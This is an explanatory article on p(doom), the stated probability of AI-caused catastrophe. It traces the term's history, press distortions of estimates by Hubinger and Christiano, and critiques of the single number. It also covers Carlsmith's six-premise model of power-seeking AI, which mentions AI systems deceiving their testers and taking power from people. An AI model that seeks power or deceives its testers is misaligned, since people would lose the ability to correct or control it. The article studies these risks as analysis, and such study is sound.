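# Objections to p(doom) from within AI safety, and the estimates proposed in its place

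## What p(doom) is and how it became a common question

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, a disaster such as human extinction from which humanity could never recover. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, have shared such estimates for years, mostly with one another. The estimate that reached the most people came from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

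He was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### What Hubinger specified and what he left open

Hubinger's estimate, which was his own and not Anthropic's, was more precise than most p(doom) figures. It was for the death of all humans by about September 2036. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*, he added in a follow-up post that today's models pose little risk and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

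He gave only a lower bound, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 70%. GDN Online pointed out that he also didn't describe how superintelligence would lead to extinction. He came closest to giving a reason when he said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, and is not clearly on track to have one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

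He also left out the conditions he was assuming, and this gap matters more than it may seem. Write E for extinction by AI within the decade and S for the event that somebody builds superintelligence in that time. Then

P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S),

where P(E | S) is a conditional probability, the probability of E given that S is true. Suppose the second term is close to zero. One person might think superintelligence 80% likely and extinction 15% likely if it comes, which gives 12%. Another might think superintelligence 15% likely and extinction 80% likely if it comes, which also gives 12%. The first expects to live with superintelligence and has every reason to work on making it safer. The second doubts that it will arrive and thinks it would probably kill everyone if it did, so preventing it looks like the obvious policy. Both would report the same p(doom).

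### How the press took it up

Within days, news coverage had lost some of the details Hubinger did specify. Coxon had written that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarized the researchers' warnings as a danger "this decade", and a subheading in The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) changed "the next decade" to "the decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate and added "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not written. That addition is the most serious error, because it makes an unconditional estimate conditional on people failing to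 act.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many people read Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall, an AI adviser to the UN, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". The writer Cal Newport called the rhetoric deranged. Politicians took the number more or less at face value. Gaydio reports that the former British minister Darren Jones cited it in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu used Coxon's post to argue for a bill on an AI "kill switch".

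Fortune (2026) judged Coxon's warning to be perhaps the first about AI to reach the mainstream. It shocked people partly because AI laboratories and the public understand such estimates differently. Axios observed that 10% can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

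### Probabilities for things that have never happened

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, which need not rest on observed frequencies. It cannot be a frequency itself, like the rate of plane crashes per million flights, because AI has never wiped out humanity. Textbooks usually explain credences through bets. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a ticket for extinction, but its likelihood can still be compared with that of a random draw. Someone whose credence is above 10% thinks extinction is more likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten balls.

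One reason to put a number on the risk is that words conceal disagreement. Two people can both call a risk serious when one means 1% and the other 60%. Another is that decisions require some weighing of stakes against odds. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers estimates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, about a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation needs no history of past extinctions, only a rough estimate of how much the work would change the odds, though that estimate may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

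Credences also have to fit together. Nobody can consistently hold that extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe, since every extinction is an existential catastrophe. This makes the definitions worth fixing:

- Extinction is the death of all humans.
- An AI takeover is AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die.
- Disempowerment is humanity permanently losing control over its future, possibly without mass death. It includes takeover, and also the slower case in which people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back.
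- An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential.

These overlap but are not identical. A terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen could cause extinction without a takeover, and a takeover could leave billions of people alive. In everyday use, "doom" may mean any of the four, or something looser. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, from which survivors might well recover.

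### Where the term came from

The earliest known uses of the term "p(doom)" are by a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, he asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). By doom he meant the end of the world in general, and he suggested that people overestimated it because doom attracts attention and sells. In 2010 he applied the term to AI and warned readers against getting their p(doom) from an organisation that wanted their donations in order to save the world. He was referring to the research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hall voiced the same suspicion in 2026, that predictions of doom serve the people who make them.

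It is unclear how the term passed from Tyler's jibes into serious use. It appears in a series of online debates that MIRI organised in late 2021. On 6 November, the safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about a scenario in which an AI system begins to manipulate people while still in training. Shah said the programmers' reaction to this early warning sign was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that changing one's mind about the reaction could change one's conclusion. In the transcript, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Shah doesn't explain p(doom) and Yudkowsky doesn't ask what it means, which suggests that the term was already common in conversation.

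After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, p(doom) estimates spread beyond the forums. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he had left Google and warned about AI. The same week, Bove (2023) put one of researcher Paul Christiano's estimates in the headline *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. By December the *New York Times* was describing p(doom) as a morbid new statistic sweeping Silicon Valley. The Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records in 2024.

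### The range of public estimates

Public answers now run from nearly zero to nearly one. The table gives a few of them, with whatever definition came attached.

| Who | Estimate | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | August 2026 | human extinction, with no deadline |
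| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | October 2026 | doom, if somebody builds superintelligence |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | in Scribner's list of September 2026 | doom, undefined |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | in Scribner's list of September 2026 | doom, undefined |

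LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree under any definition of doom, but it is much harder to tell who disagrees with whom in the middle of the table. Amodei's 25% is for things going really badly, which could happen without everyone dying, and he set no date, so it may not conflict with Hubinger's 10%. Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence. Leaving aside what he counts as doom, his estimate would come to about 25% over Hubinger's ten-year period if he thought there was an even chance of superintelligence in that time, and to 10% if he thought the chance was one in five.

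At a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton said that his own reasoning put the risk above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% after allowing for the people who think it is lower. The higher number is his inside view, and the lower one, which gives weight to other people's opinions, is his all-things-considered view. Averaging the public estimates therefore counts some opinions twice, because Hinton's 10–20% already includes other people's. Surveys avoid selecting for famous people, but their medians depend on how the question is worded.

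Gowers, who came to the subject recently, says that in some circles it is not extreme to put the chance of AI killing everyone within five years at 30%.

### Critics outside the field and inside it

Many outside critics doubt that the number has any basis. For the data journalist Amanda Shendruk it is "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a forecast of rain rests on physics and long records and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a century of aviation data, while extinction by AI has no baseline of any kind. Averaging the experts does not help, in her view, because many baseless numbers make one baseless number. What gives an expert's figure its force is the expert's reputation, and meanwhile the talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud with deepfakes. (She also gives Hubinger's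 deadline as 2030.)

Hinton has conceded her premise, telling CNN in August 2026 that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". But the lack of data undermines a confident 0% as much as it undermines 10%, and governments have to decide how to treat the companies in the meantime. Shendruk's point about reputation seems stronger. Hubinger published a figure without explaining how he reached it, so his readers could only decide whether to trust him.

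In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. This is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would survive to check the result. Harford is not against forecasting, and he describes a newer project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of several sizes, including smaller ones that people would survive to observe. Those forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 below 5%. AI cannot kill everyone without killing a billion people, so their figure for extinction must also be below 5%. That is less than half of Hubinger's minimum, over more than twice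 the time.

Harford's deeper worry is that even an accurate forecast may not be useful. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what form the computers would take. Even if their total was exactly right, they could not have used it to foresee laptops and game consoles.

That story comes close to what critics inside AI safety say. Most of them take the danger seriously, and some have very high numbers of their own: Yudkowsky, who regards the exchange of p(doom)s as a badge of group identity, puts the risk above 95%. They do not complain that the probability of catastrophe is meaningless or that the fear is hype. They object to p(doom) as a summary of what a person believes, on these grounds:

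- The number merges outcomes as different as extinction and a bloodless loss of control, and often merges dates as well.
- People give different answers when the wording of the question or the format of the answer changes.
- No one can ever score it, because if doom comes there will be nobody left to check the forecasts.
- A single figure hides how far the risk depends on what governments, companies and researchers do next.
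- Within the field, stating a p(doom) can work as a sign of which camp a person belongs to.

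## Paul Christiano's separate estimates for separate outcomes

Anyone who thinks p(doom) merges too many outcomes can give each outcome its own probability. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and was then running the non-profit Alignment Research Center, published a list of such estimates on 27 April 2023. He said he did so largely because some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he had recently quoted on a podcast.

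### The estimates of 2023

| Outcome | Probability | Time window | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | none given, though he expected almost all of the risk to fall within 10 years of powerful AI | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die | 20% | within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
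| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | 46% | within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other mistakes |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half. He used "takeover" to mean an outcome, with or without deaths, in which AI systems govern the world and neither share human values nor care much about helping people.

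Adding up the three totals would count some outcomes twice. The 11% for most people dying because of a takeover is part of both the 22% and the 20%. Because 11% is half of 22%, the estimates imply that Christiano expected most people to survive in about half of takeovers, or somewhat fewer if many deaths came more than ten years after powerful AI.

The 9% is hard to fit into a single p(doom). It covers mass death while technology is changing very fast, perhaps in a war fought with new weapons. Christiano wouldn't describe all of these deaths as "from AI", although he doubted that the distinction would comfort most people. The final 15% covers futures in which no AI takes over and most people live, but humanity drives itself crazy, creates a permanent dystopia or makes unwise commitments that it can't undo.

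So Christiano could truthfully have given his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% on the same day. In the week after he published the list, one headline gave his estimate as 10 to 20% and another as 50%. Both are close to estimates on the list, though readers who saw both headlines probably assumed that one was wrong.

Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Only the 15% chance that AI built by humans takes over had much to do with his own research, and he advised against deferring even to that. At this level of precision, the difference between 20% and 22% is meaningless. The choice of outcome changes his estimate by a factor of four, though, which is more than the day-to-day variation of about a factor of two.

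The ten years begin when somebody builds powerful AI, not on a calendar date, so people who expected it in 2030 and in 2080 could agree on every estimate. The estimates account for people's efforts to prevent the worst outcomes. When a reader asked about a world in which nobody tried, Christiano raised the 15% to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario.

### His estimates in 2026

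Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) described a "meaningful risk" that AI would cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but gave no number. Two months later he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano still treated deaths as a separate question, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition or shortly afterwards.

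A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano how large the risk of takeover was over the next six to twelve months. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

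In the lectures, he had also put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He had given maybe a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop a member of the audience from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. The 20% can be higher than the 10% for takeover because AI could do a great deal of harm in a failed attempt.

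These five estimates cover three outcomes under at least two sets of conditions, and writers soon confused them. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opens by suggesting that the chance of avoiding a takeover in the next year or so may be a coin toss at best. Christiano had given the coin flip as the odds on the most reckless path, and the passage Wilkins quotes sets no deadline. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) keeps the condition and gives the period as three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also keeps the condition but changes the outcome from takeover to things ending "disastrously". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives only the 10% in the headline and explains the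 conditions below it.

These numbers are hard to compare with those of 2023, but they suggest that Christiano's expectations about timing have changed much more than his estimate for a world in which developers make little effort to avoid a takeover. That estimate was about 50% then and is about 50% now, although the two conditions are not quite the same. In 2023 he gave takeover a 22% chance in total. If that were still his total, nearly half of that risk would fall in the next twelve months.

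### Dates, conditions and kinds of doom

Christiano's answers of 2023 differ mainly in the outcome. Isaac King, a LessWrong writer who wants people to drop the term altogether, is more concerned with dates and conditions. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things that people may mean by it:

- AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years.
- AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years.
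- Everyone dies soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, given that somebody builds it.
- Everyone dies soon after somebody builds superintelligence, given that somebody builds it.

King says there are about ten more. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the probability that AI *ever* kills everyone, and some people include nuclear war and climate change. A speaker's estimate may also be either an inside view or an all-things-considered view.

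The meanings matter because each invites a different argument. Two people who disagree about the next ten years may really disagree about whether language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can become AGI at all. If they are talking about what follows AGI, the dispute may be over how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence. Given superintelligence, it comes down to how hard alignment is. People who haven't said which probability they mean can spend an evening offering evidence about language models to someone who has already assumed superintelligence. (King also complains that the term has become a badge of a subculture.)

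Nathan Barnard objects in *Taboo P(doom)* that "doom" covers very different outcomes, from everybody dying to a future in which everyone ever born lives a very good life but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it could have had. The second outcome can also count as an existential catastrophe, but mainly for total utilitarians, who judge a future by its total well-being and so count it as an enormous loss if trillions of happy people never exist. Somebody who thinks that failing to create a happy person is nothing like killing one could reasonably care more about preventing a permanent totalitarian state than about preventing that loss.

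Barnard adds that two people with the same p(doom) may fear different outcomes. One may fear that AI will take people apart for their atoms, and the other that people will slowly lose control while living comfortably. Measures that would prevent the first outcome may do nothing about the second. He also thinks the two outcomes call for different prior probabilities, which a single prior for "doom" hides.

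Readers of Barnard's post found further ambiguities. One split extinction into two cases, depending on whether the machines that replace humanity have any moral value, and thought conscious machines with a rich culture might be "not so bad" as successors. Barnard agreed this was important, provided the machines lived good lives. Another proposed four outcomes, in which humans either die out or remain on Earth, and the future holds either a lot of value or very little. A third noticed that p(doom) could mean the probability that catastrophe is already inevitable, as in "we're doomed". That would be lower than the probability that catastrophe happens, since people may also fail to prevent an avoidable one.

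### Alice and Bob

A commenter on King's post imagined a conversation in which two people misunderstand each other because they define "doom" differently. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will very probably lose control of its future. She isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob takes "doom" to mean extinction, so he asks her why AI would want to kill everyone. He thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but when Alice asks for his p(doom), he says about 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob considers disempowerment only 5% likely.

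Their estimates of disempowerment are five percentage points apart, and Bob's is higher, but they now believe that they are 85 points apart. Their serious disagreement is that Bob accepts the loss of human control in exchange for having AI. Neither of them has noticed this, and they won't discover it by arguing about probabilities.

The technical term might not have been any clearer. The same commenter pointed out that people often use "doom" interchangeably with "existential risk", which includes disempowerment, but another reader objected that "existential" didn't mean this. A further commenter traced the term to a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom but thought it had no precise meaning in plain English. That commenter would have guessed that it included the collapse of society, but probably not a future in which humanity can never expand beyond the solar system, and advised people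 to talk directly about extinction, takeover or whatever else they had in mind.

### Three answers from one set of beliefs

Even someone with perfectly definite beliefs can't give *the* p(doom). Take a person who holds that

P(superintelligence by 2036) = 60%,

P(takeover | superintelligence) = 30%,

P(extinction | takeover) = 50%,

and who thinks, for simplicity, that only a superintelligence could take over and that AI could cause extinction only after a takeover. Asked for a p(doom), this person might answer 30%, the chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives. The chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 and takes over is 60% × 30% = 18%. The chance that it arrives by then, takes over and causes human extinction is 18% × 50% = 9%. All three are honest answers.

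New information also affects the three estimates differently. Suppose that a shortage of chips delays AI and the person's probability of superintelligence by 2036 falls from 60% to 20%. The 18% becomes 6% and the 9% becomes 3%, but the 30% doesn't change. Suppose instead that new evidence suggests AI systems would keep humans alive after a takeover, and P(extinction | takeover) drops from 50% to 10%. The 9% falls to 1.8% and the other two don't change. A newspaper that asked this person for an updated p(doom) could report a large drop or no change, depending on which definition the person used.

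Separate estimates can reveal disagreements that the totals hide. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12%, far below Christiano's 46%, and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong reader divided Buterin's 9% by his 12% and found that, given doom, he thought extinction by 2050 at least 75% likely. The equivalent for Christiano in 2023 was at most 20% ÷ 46%, or 43%, and probably less, since "most humans die" falls short of extinction. The time windows don't match exactly, but Buterin seems to have expected doom to mean early death, while Christiano gave more than half of his 46% to bad futures that most people live to see.

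### Asking several questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions instead of one to about 117 people who studied the long-term risks of AI. They came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes and the funder Open Philanthropy, and a few had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and how likely the same outcome was because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

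Forty-four people (38%) replied. The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent gave roughly 2% to both, and another gave 98% and 96%.

Some of the most useful answers came from people whose two probabilities were far apart. One respondent gave 20% and 90%, because they thought enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 15% and 50%. One reason for such a gap is that companies may ignore the research's recommendations. A single p(doom) could not have shown that these respondents expected AI to go wrong in ways that more technical research alone would not prevent.

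The questions were also ambiguous, even though several experts had helped Bensinger word them. One respondent couldn't tell whether "drastically less than it could have been" meant a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been better still, and tried to answer somewhere in between. Barnard complains about the same gap between these two outcomes. Another respondent gave 50% to the second question but thought the answer was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

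The averages are also weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes. On the second question, the mean answer was 80% among the MIRI staff who replied and 28% among people who named another employer. In a separate survey, a similar population estimated the chance of existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including deliberate misuse. This broader question should have produced higher answers, but the median was 10%. Fewer of that survey's respondents came from MIRI, and its multiple-choice format had fourteen options below 10%, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to people's beliefs.

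In 2023 Bensinger drew a chart of a dozen or so statements for people to mark with their own probabilities, because he was tired of arguments on Twitter about which tribe a person belonged to. Most of the statements were about "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They covered whether it will exist by 2035, whether it will exist by 2100, and, if somebody builds it, whether AI will be *able* to disempower humanity within ten years and whether it will actually do so. Other statements were about whether governments would handle the risk reasonably, whether researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem in time, and whether it would be a huge tragedy never to build such AI.

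One of the people who filled it in was Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government. Another participant could see at once that they differed most in how confident Tang was that researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem and that governments would behave sensibly. A different reader was baffled that Tang gave a 99% chance that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but a 1% chance that it would exist by 2100. Tang expected human scientists to improve so much in the meantime that AI would no longer be better than they were. A p(doom) alone would not have revealed this view, which the reader found extremely wild.

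A dozen statements are too many for a conversation. Isabel Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, wants something that people can answer at a cocktail party, and suggests five questions:

1. In what year will there be transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did?
2. If there is no further regulation of AI, how likely is gradual disempowerment by AI systems before 2050?
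3. Do the main risks come from bad actors who use AI to build destructive technologies and concentrate power, or from AI systems that seek to eliminate humanity?
4. How heavily should the government regulate the development of AI?
5. Should leading AI companies have to open-source their models, so that everyone has equal access to the most powerful ones?

Dahlgren would convert each answer to a scale from −1 to 1 and plot the first three on separate axes, so that people could see how far apart their views were. Her second question is a p(doom) with an outcome, a deadline and a condition attached. The third requires a choice between criminals and murderous machines, which many people would refuse to make. Someone whose main fear is the gradual disempowerment in question 2 might blame neither. The last two questions are about policy, and people's answers may depend as much on their politics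 as on their beliefs about AI.

More categories don't help with outcomes that nobody has thought of. One commenter answered Christiano's list with a similar set of estimates, including a 33% chance that the outcome wouldn't fit any of the categories very well. The commenter noticed that many of their other numbers were close to Christiano's and took this mostly as a sign of how uninformative such numbers are.

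### The case for keeping the number

The easiest reply to King and Barnard is that a speaker can define p(doom) in one sentence. Dahlgren agrees that the bare term is ambiguous, but says a question is much more informative if it specifies a scenario, such as gradual disempowerment from power-seeking AI within a decade if there are no regulations. She also thinks critics may be taking the bare question too literally. In her experience, people who ask it at a party just want to hear somebody's general views on AI safety.

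In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" as a result of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. This comes close to a one-sentence definition, because the outcome is clear. But the sentence has no date, and it doesn't make clear whether the 50% assumes that somebody builds such systems. Irving stated that condition separately on X later that month. Hubinger's estimate had an outcome and a date, but no condition. One sentence could include all three, though this seems to be harder than it looks.

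The other reply is that words are no clearer than numbers. King recommends telling people who are uncomfortable with probability that AI is risky, or that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. A commenter objected that people could answer that all technologies are risky and we're still here, and saw no way to rebut that without probabilities. King replied that at least the other person would then have brought up probability first. That may be good rhetoric, but with it King concedes that the number is needed in the end. Christiano's own statements support the commenter. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" in the "very near term", which could have meant 2% in five years or 30% in one. His readers learned that he meant roughly 10% within a year only after Patel asked him for a number.

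The ambiguity objection is therefore a reason to define the number, but only a weak reason to give it up. The objection keeps some force because definitions tend to get lost when estimates are repeated. Christiano defined his terms more carefully than almost anyone, yet Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, list him as "46%", between "50%" for Holden Karnofsky and ">80%" for Dan Hendrycks. They reproduce an illustration of his separate estimates and warn after the list that definitions and time frames vary. If they had used his estimate for takeover, he would have appeared beside Yoshua Bengio's 20%. The campaign group PauseAI publishes a similar list and admits that the missing time horizons make comparison difficult.

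A list of estimates can include what each one measures, as the table kept by the research group AI Impacts does. Its two estimates from 2020 by the philosopher Toby Ord are a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity does not survive in charge of its future *if* something more intelligent than humans appears this century. The two are consistent if Ord thought there was about an even chance of such an intelligence appearing. The table also gives Christiano's estimate from 2019 that failures to align AI make the future 10% worse on average. This is an expected loss rather than a probability, and it could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or from the certain loss of a tenth of the future's value.

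## Joseph Carlsmith's report: one probability built from six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, broke a single outcome into the steps that lead to it. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives each of six premises a probability and multiplies them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Readers who disagree with that figure can identify the premise they dispute. Christiano's later list doesn't let them do this for his 22% estimate of AI takeover.

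### The six premises

The report is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what they would gain by having more power over people. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any objective, a system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to take power from people and stop them from taking it back.

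| Premise | Carlsmith's value, 2021 | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
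| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each value is a conditional probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5 is much higher than Carlsmith's overall probability that AI will disempower humanity, because it applies to a world in which misaligned systems are already in use and have done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas.

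Premises 3 and 5 reduce the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to build a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, though he expected it to be very hard to build one that would never seek power. He expected testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the systems deceived their testers. On premise 5, he thought people might respond to such damage with product recalls, laws and treaties, much as some countries turned away from nuclear power after accidents.

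In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers could not tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

### How far the result moves

Written out in full, the calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051.

Raising one premise by ten percentage points doesn't change much:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Premise 1, from 65% to 75% | 5.9% |
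| Premise 2, from 80% to 90% | 5.8% |
| Premise 3, from 40% to 50% | 6.4% |
| Premise 4, from 65% to 75% | 5.9% |
| Premise 5, from 40% to 50% | 6.4% |
| Premise 6, from 95% to 100% (the most it can rise) | 5.4% |

Adding ten percentage points to a premise's probability has the largest proportional effect when that probability is low. Going from 40% to 50% raises the overall probability by a quarter, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth.

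Small changes to all six premises have a large combined effect. Raising them all together brings the total to 12.7%, and lowering them all by ten points brings it to 1.6%. Two people with these views would sound much alike when discussing any one premise, yet their totals would differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. His revision to over 10% could have come from small changes to every premise or from doubling premise 3 alone.

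### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities for the premises. Carlsmith (2021) published the first reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and added others later. Ten of the twelve reviewers gave probabilities for at least five of the six premises. The last column shows each reviewer's overall probability, which need not equal the product of their probabilities for the premises.

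| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
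| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

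Nate Soares of MIRI, who preferred a shorter chain, came to more than 77%. An anonymous computer scientist came to less than 0.001%.

Wallace and the software engineer both had a p(doom) of 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anybody would build APS systems by 2070, but thought major damage almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer expected the systems to arrive, but thought people would respond to early warnings in time to prevent major damage. If both learned that APS systems were feasible, Wallace's other probabilities would imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's about 2.5%.

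Aschenbrenner's total was about a tenth of Carlsmith's, although they gave the same probabilities for premises 2, 3 and 4. Aschenbrenner thought APS systems less likely by 2070 (a factor of 2.6), people more likely to regain control (a factor of 2), and a loss of control less likely to be catastrophic (a factor of 1.9). He suspected that the AI systems' values would be only subtly wrong, and possibly better than ours, so the last disagreement is partly about ethics. Comparing the estimates premise by premise shows which three claims someone would have to argue for to change his mind.

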